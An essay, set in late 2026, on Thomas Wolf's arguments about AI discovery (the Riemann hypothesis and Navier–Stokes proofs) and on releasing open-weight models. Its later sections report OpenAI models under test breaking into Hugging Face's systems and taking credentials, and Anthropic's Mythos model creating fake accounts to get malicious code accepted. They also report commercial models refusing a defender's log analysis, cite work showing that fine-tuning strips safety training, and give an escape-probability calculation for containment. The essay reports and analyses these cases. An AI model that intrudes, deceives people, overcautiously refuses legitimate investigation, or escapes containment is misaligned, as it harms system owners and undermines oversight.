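This is strong evidence against the idea that a model can only defer to its training data, because the literature it learned from treated both hypotheses as working assumptions and the model still refuted them. It is weaker evidence that models can ask questions. People had already stated both hypotheses precisely enough that each could only be true or false, and a good researcher would try to prove and to disprove them. Einstein had no such list of stated assumptions to test. But the refutation does raise new questions, such as which of the dependent results survive, whether or not the model would pursue them.

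### Fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The second equation means the fluid doesn't compress. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations are the version without viscosity. Quanta Magazine says mathematicians sometimes use contrived forces to make a fluid misbehave, but the prize problem requires the force to be smooth.

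In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the prize problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who were working on a rival proof, released results on the Euler equations and several related ones at about the same time. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) described how their method works. It starts from an existing flow and adds a small, localised, high-frequency ripple. The slower flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and the method then adds a finer one. The ripples barely disturb the slower flow, which keeps the construction under control. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, but on similar equations they needed a force that wasn't completely smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster made the force smooth. Tao writes that their arguments contained significant AI input and that the two had spent weeks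 reworking them into an acceptable form.

By November they had a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof follows one of the routes experts expected. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one. People therefore supplied both the question and the general plan. These results fit Wolf's description of a brilliant student better than any others of the year.

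### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, which came on 20 November 2026, is the hardest case for Wolf's argument. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tao had explained in March why mathematicians prize this problem. They were fairly sure that solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. That is close to Wolf's standard, though Tao described it for other reasons.

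The overall plan is fairly simple. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the hard part is to show that a certain combination of sums over the primes stays below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout stretches that run from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y and for ε as small as one likes. A zero to the right of the line would eventually force the combination above that limit, so there can't be one. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the left.

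The proof gets the bound by adapting an idea that Sergei Stepanov used in a simpler setting, to count the solutions of an equation instead of primes. He built a polynomial that vanishes (equals zero) many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then N·m ≤ D. N is therefore at most D/m, and a larger m gives a tighter bound. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times.

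Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge got them to the point of combining two quite different ideas from a toy version of the problem, and found the right setting for imitating it. That led them to consider chaining theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum of length X, with each lift representing one repeat of a zero. Alpöge writes that this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November.

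The proof joins classical estimates about primes to theta lifts, Galois representations and other machinery from the last fifty years of number theory. But the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectures, has been linking many of these fields since the 1960s. The other half of Wolf's bar is whether the new combination opens a fruitful area, which nobody can know yet. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough to judge.

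Alpöge released an enormously important but inelegant AI proof, the opposite of the beautiful proof of limited importance that Wolf expected. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Independent checkers confirmed the proof within a day, but understanding it takes much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide that still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation dated 2 December, relies on the Lean proof for the central arithmetic bound.

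### Whether the models asked anything

Wolf's claim that models don't generate new knowledge is no longer tenable. Nobody knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true or that the 3SUM hypothesis was false before these results, which are hard to describe as merely filling gaps in human knowledge. His separate claim, that models answer questions but don't ask them, is still defensible, because every famous result above settled a problem that people had already listed as open. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, adds that people gave the models the history of earlier attempts along with the problems.

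The companies even work from the same list of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same 1979 conjecture within hours of each other in late November. The conjecture, by Leslie Valiant, compares two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that in Valiant's model of computation, there is no comparably fast method for the permanent. That two rival systems proved the same theorem almost at once seems to fit Wolf's remark to Nolan that the answer is often obvious once someone has asked the question, although mathematicians had known this question for 47 years without finding the answer obvious.

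But Wolf's own faster-than-light example makes it hard to separate asking questions from answering them. In that example, a goal is not yet a research question, and "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" is a goal in the same sense. Anyone who pursues it has to ask which simpler problem to imitate, what could replace repeated zeros, and how long the chain of lifts should be. Claude asked and answered at least the last of these. Wolf's example shows what he wanted it to show only if such questions count, and if they do, models now ask good ones.

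The Riemann case isn't enough to settle this, because Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on the problem, chose the toy version and the setting. OpenAI's October release is better evidence. It contained hundreds of results (Torres gives 377, Williams 706), and according to Torres most came from a single prompt. In those cases no expert turned the goal into research questions. But the problems were much less famous, and a single prompt can still contain a very well-posed question.

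People who praise AI's originality mostly mean something less than posing a new problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that AI is starting to find connections that can lead researchers in unexpected directions. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, takes a position close to Wolf's in the Huxiu interview. He argues that current AI searches among combinations of existing concepts and cannot form a new one, as people once did with number. He doubts that any program ever will, and expects it to take at least another 20 to 30 years for AI to independently make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He gave the interview in August, before the biggest results, but none of those results clearly contains such a new concept.

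In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published a statement criticising AI companies for treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major problems. But in a passage Frank quotes, they wrote that solving is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground". The medallists distinguish solving from understanding, while Wolf distinguishes answering questions from asking them. A person can understand an old theorem perfectly without ever asking anything new, so the statement does not necessarily support Wolf's argument.

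Both distinctions matter for what happens after a proof. A few days earlier, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI solution to the fluid problem might contaminate it as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use in engineering, so the problem's value lies in the methods and questions that people would develop while solving it. If nobody understands the proof, those questions may never arise. As one way this can go wrong, Torres describes a finding by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's fluid result does not match the written one, so the computer check does not establish whether the written argument works.

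Mathematicians have begun to discuss what to reward instead. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to what proofs of open problems have received. According to The Decoder, Tao expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what research should aim at. That is the role Wolf gives people, but they would keep it partly because they want to, which doesn't show that machines couldn't do it.

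### Wolf's test and attempts at it

Wolf proposed testing a model on a recent discovery it cannot know about, ideally a modern equivalent of special relativity, to see whether it starts asking the right questions without having been trained on the answer or the concepts behind it. He wanted the test to reward models for challenging their own training data, following bold "what if" assumptions, and drawing a general idea from a tiny hint. He admitted that the test would be hard to build, because most models train on nearly everything people have written.

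A few weeks before the essay, Google had run a similar test of its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating Gemini models. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. They put the question to the system, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs: the pieces pick up tails from different viruses, which let them enter different bacteria. However, the group had already reported in 2023 that these pieces take tails from viruses, so much of the answer was in print. Wolf wrote that models hadn't connected published facts in a useful way. The system had still done that, although Penadés had asked the question.

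Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The date makes this a different test from Wolf's. Einstein had published the crucial idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, in 1907, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have Einstein's question in its training data and would need to find the mathematics that answers it. That would be a major achievement, but Wolf could still say that the model had answered a question someone else had asked, as a straight-A student does. A test of whether a model could come up with the question itself would need a cutoff before 1907.

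Researchers have already trained models on old text alone. One, Ranke-4B, has four billion parameters and was trained on about 80 billion tokens written before its cutoff of 1913. Its makers built it for historians, not as an attempt at Hassabis's test, but it illustrates the test's difficulty. FineWeb is almost 200 times as large as Ranke-4B's training data. If a model this small failed to discover general relativity, the most likely explanation would be that the model is weak.

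Success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge can reach the model. Scanned old books sometimes include modern introductions and footnotes, and catalogues give some books the wrong date. The examiner, who knows the answer, can also give it away by choosing which experiments to mention in the prompt. Open problems avoid this kind of leak, so the proofs of 2026 are strong evidence about a model's ability to answer questions. But open problems can't test its ability to ask them in the same way, because there is no answer key for good questions, and an examiner who accepted only Einstein's question would fail a model that asked a better one.

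### The pace of science

Something like Amodei's compression may already be under way in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz, shortly before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved until about 2035. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

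The natural sciences have seen nothing comparable. Dumé (2026), in *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, reports a success in physics, but as the title indicates, the obstacle was mathematical. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains the difference. A program can check a candidate proof almost instantly and at almost no cost, so a model can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. In biomedicine, every test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but evidence for the full cycle, in which results lead to better hypotheses and new experiments, is still mostly anecdotal.

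A September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech gives a rough idea of the pace. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science*, asked 637 American and British scientists about their work. On average they said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. If someone who works forty hours put all of that time into more of the same work, output would rise by a factor of

40 / (40 − 7) ≈ 1.21

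which is a long way from ten. These are the scientists' own estimates, and hours saved would miss a discovery that nobody could have made without AI. Google also sells the tools in question, though that makes the modest figure more believable.

The survey's other main finding was that about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. This bears directly on Wolf's argument, because if science were short of good questions, laboratories with AI should be running out of things worth testing. Wolf could answer that hypotheses are easy to produce and that most of the untested ones are probably dull. But somebody still has to run the experiments to find out which ones aren't, and testing an unconventional idea takes as long as testing a conventional one.

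## The dispute over releasing open models

Wolf has also argued publicly about who should hold powerful models. In 2023, two days after Hugging Face released an open alternative to ChatGPT, he spoke on the World Economic Forum's podcast about AI becoming a "common good of humanity" that everyone could understand and use.

### Wolf's reasons for openness

He made a fuller case early in 2025, in a reply to another essay by Amodei. Amodei had written that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still behind the American labs, and that the United States should keep restricting exports of AI chips to China. In *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, Wolf called the essay "quite painful to read", although he admires Anthropic and uses Claude for difficult programming.

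Wolf complained that outsiders couldn't check Amodei's comparison because it relied on unpublished tests and a vague figure for the cost of Anthropic's model. Anyone could test DeepSeek's model, and he pointed to Open-R1 as the attempt to replace the training data missing from its release.

He also rejected the idea of a race between two countries. A company in Europe, Africa or South America could run DeepSeek's model without sending data to China, and developers around the world had already published several hundred modified versions. This answers only part of Amodei's argument. Amodei cared about who would have the chips to train and run much more powerful systems, and downloading a model doesn't provide them. It also doesn't give users a right to the laboratory's next model, which the laboratory may keep private.

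Wolf expects resilience to be one of the main benefits of openness in the long run. If all internet traffic went through one company's data centres, he writes, a single outage would stop the world. Many companies can host the same open model, so its users can switch. Suppose each host is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If three hosts fail independently, all of them are down together for

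0.01³ = 0.000001

of the time, or about half a minute a year. Real failures are less independent than that. Wolf's own example is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, but CrowdStrike's software was running on its customers' own computers, and one faulty update crashed millions of them at once. Local copies help only if nobody else can change them all overnight. Someone who has downloaded an open model does have that protection.

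In a June 2026 post, Wolf called the goal "civilizational resilience". He fears events like the one that month, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July.

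Wolf thinks openness gives Europe an opportunity too, especially in robotics. A robot has to react quickly, which limits the size of the model it can run, so owning the largest data centre doesn't guarantee success. In *Laura Modiano (OpenAI) & Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face) Fireside* (2026), he says European teams can train small models, build on open ones and draw on a long industrial history. He told Sequoia Capital that individuals with ideas for automating manual tests were already trying to build businesses around the LeRobot arm. These are good reasons to release small models, which few people want to restrict, but they don't show that anyone should release a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

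Wolf has said little about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and he doesn't appear to have published a probability. Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026) reports that Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, puts the risk close to zero and sees the real danger in building AI behind closed doors. Wolf's recent warnings are about models that attack other people's systems without being instructed to, which he considers a serious and unsolved problem.

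### The case against releasing weights

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but none of this is possible with an open model once thousands of people have copied the weights. The June withdrawal cut off Anthropic's customers, but the same control could also be used to cut off a criminal.

Guardrails are the filters and trained refusals that stop a model from helping with requests judged dangerous. People who run a model themselves can leave out the filters and undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the refusals in Meta's largest chat model of the time with one graphics processor and less than $200.

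Open models also trail the frontier by only three to six months, according to the usual estimate reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will therefore soon be available without guardrails. Defenders can use the interval to find and fix weaknesses, but how much this helps depends on the threat. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best. Wolf's examples of open models helping defenders come from computing, where his case is easiest to make.

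Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues more cautiously that some models may be too risky to release, at least at first, and that developers can get many of the benefits of release by giving selected outsiders access.

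In a July 2026 statement that Perrigo quotes, Amodei said that he had never advocated a ban and wouldn't support one. But he was terrified that models might soon be used in cyber and biological attacks, where the attacker has a built-in advantage. He wanted governments to test every model above a certain level of capability before release, whether open or closed. He wrote that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Such a rule would probably stop open models more often, because a closed model can pass if its guardrails hold, while a sensible examiner would have to test an open model with its guardrails removed.

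Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reply that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with search engines and other tools. They found that most research on misuse hadn't measured it. Their reply was a good one in 2024 but is weaker now that models can break into a company's computer systems without human help.

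### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets. To find out what the intruders had done, the security team used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events.

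The team first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials in the log from going to another company.

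The disclosure says that Hugging Face's existing alarm system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, raised the alert, and that the refusals came later, during the analysis. Some accounts overstate GLM-5.2's role, including Perrigo's, which says that Hugging Face could only detect the intrusion by using that model. The disclosure adds that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

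Wolf thanked OpenAI for its transparency in a post on X on 21 July and wrote that defenders need nearly frontier-level tools "within hours or even minutes", not directions to a "closed-door, vetted application programme". He told the BBC that the attack was "a wake up call" and that this kind of attack would become one of the most common, as *Hugging Face Calls Autonomous OpenAI Model Attack a Wake Up Call* reports. The programmer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

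The refusals delayed the defenders, and an open model solved their problem. But vetted access to a closed model might have worked as well. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model before an attack happens, and a company with time for that also has time to apply for vetted access. Wolf's complaint about delay therefore applies mainly to companies that haven't prepared. An open model still keeps sensitive data within the company, and no supplier can cut off access to it during an emergency. But running one costs money, and one commenter under the disclosure asked whether a small firm without a huge server could analyse such an attack with a much smaller model or was helpless.

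Closed models carried out the attack, so keeping their weights private did not prevent it, but it meant that one company could shut them down. Nobody could shut down copies of an open model on criminals' computers. If the usual estimate of the gap between open and closed models is right, open models as capable as the ones that attacked in July should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Defenders will have those models too, but we can't infer from GLM-5.2's success which side will gain more, because reading a log after an attack is much easier than keeping an intruder out.

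Within days, many companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and Nvidia and dozens of others had formed an alliance to build open tools for cyberdefence. OpenAI and Google later signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

### Wolf's Financial Times article

Wolf discussed the models themselves in a Financial Times article on 10 September, which 鲍 summarises in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文：闭源工具失守，安全解法在开源模型*. According to this summary, developers rely on three layers of protection. Containment keeps a model away from outside systems, guardrails monitor and restrict its behaviour, and alignment trains it to have the aims its makers intend, so that it won't want to do harm. The first two layers failed in July, and Wolf writes that the models never judged deception or breaking in to be unacceptable. He argues that without better alignment, developers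 are only adding more defences around a rotten core.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose containment stops 99.9% of attempts to get out. A model that tries once will almost certainly stay inside, but one that makes a thousand independent attempts gets out with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A well-aligned model wouldn't keep trying. Wolf was even more worried by a case in which Anthropic's Mythos model created several fake online accounts to persuade a software developer to accept malicious code. In both cases, someone had given a model a difficult security challenge, and the harm was a side effect.

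This diagnosis is awkward for Wolf's own position, because alignment is the only safeguard left if an open model's developer can't contain it after release and users can remove its guardrails. Users can also train the alignment away. Better alignment would still reduce accidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI intended, but it would do much less to stop people who intend harm.

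Wolf proposes that AI developers publish their research on safety and alignment, so that every team can learn from the others' mistakes, and that they build open-weight models for defence and get them into wide use before the next attack. A closed laboratory could adopt the first proposal immediately, because it doesn't require releasing weights. Wolf also announced that Hugging Face was forming an Open Alignment team to work on the safety of open models, including cybersecurity, and called for a hundred times as much transparency and research investment in the field.

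### Zephyr, an earlier attempt at open alignment

Hugging Face had done alignment work openly before, with more modest aims. Baseten's *Hugging Face* describes the company's H4 team, which wanted models to be "helpful, honest, harmless, and huggy". The team's best-known model is Zephyr, which Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe in *Zephyr*. Wolf is the paper's last author.

They started from Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations that an OpenAI model had generated. Next they took some 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models, which GPT-4 had scored. For each prompt, they treated the answer with the highest score as preferred and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They then trained Zephyr to favour the preferred answers, using a method called direct preference optimisation.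 For each pair, it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The bracket starts at zero and grows as the model shifts towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, which lowers the quantity to be minimised. The training took only a few hours, and the team did not need people to grade any answers.

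On MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, ten times as large, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On another test, AlpacaEval, the Llama model scored slightly higher than Zephyr. GPT-4 marked both tests and had also supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr, so the scores partly measure how closely Zephyr matched GPT-4's preferences. Although Zephyr was an open model, its training in conversation relied on two closed models.

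The paper states that the work did not consider safety, such as whether the model would produce harmful text or give illegal advice. On the model's Hub page, the team reported that removing the built-in alignment from the training data raised the MT-Bench score, and warned that Zephyr would probably produce problematic text if asked to. Zephyr was thus aligned only in the sense that it gave answers people tend to like. It showed that a small team can change a model's behaviour cheaply, but Lermen and his colleagues showed the same thing by removing Llama's refusals. The Open Alignment team will have to add the safety training that Zephyr lacked and make it withstand other people's fine-tuning, which is much harder.

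### China, Nvidia and control of open models

Wolf wants open models to keep AI out of the hands of a few companies, but a few companies make most of the best ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases for 2023, from Meta and the French company Mistral, and four from February to August 2026, from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot AI. Delangue said in August that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, the largest share of any country (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Downloads are a rough measure, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. The figure is still a reason to qualify Wolf's hopes for European sovereignty, because a European company that runs a Chinese model controls its own copy but depends on China for a better one.

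On 3 September 2026, a week before Wolf's article appeared, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion will go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is roughly 86 times annual revenue.

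In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that its users will remain free to choose other clouds and other companies' chips. The promise about models is easy to believe because Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs AI, so it gains from having many customers with their own models. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* makes the stronger claim that everything Nvidia does is an effort to avoid a consolidated world. The promise about chips goes against Nvidia's interests, and the company could keep it while still making new features work first and best on its own hardware.

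Hugging Face used to give a different reason for trusting it. In Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*, an employee says that no single investor controlled the company, which had given it "freedom and neutrality". The sale removes that safeguard. The French site Souveraine.tech argues that founders who spend years invoking community, independence or Europe take on a responsibility that they can't pass to their investors when they sell.

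Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that US Justice Department officials are also asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. It also reported that Huang had lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned to it on 1 December. His brief removal shows that he may not remain in charge to keep the promises he made.

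Wolf doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the sale. By his own reasoning about outages, he should worry that one chipmaker, Nvidia, will own the place where most developers get their open models. His opponents' main objection is that downloaded copies can't be recalled, which offers some reassurance here because Nvidia couldn't recall them either.
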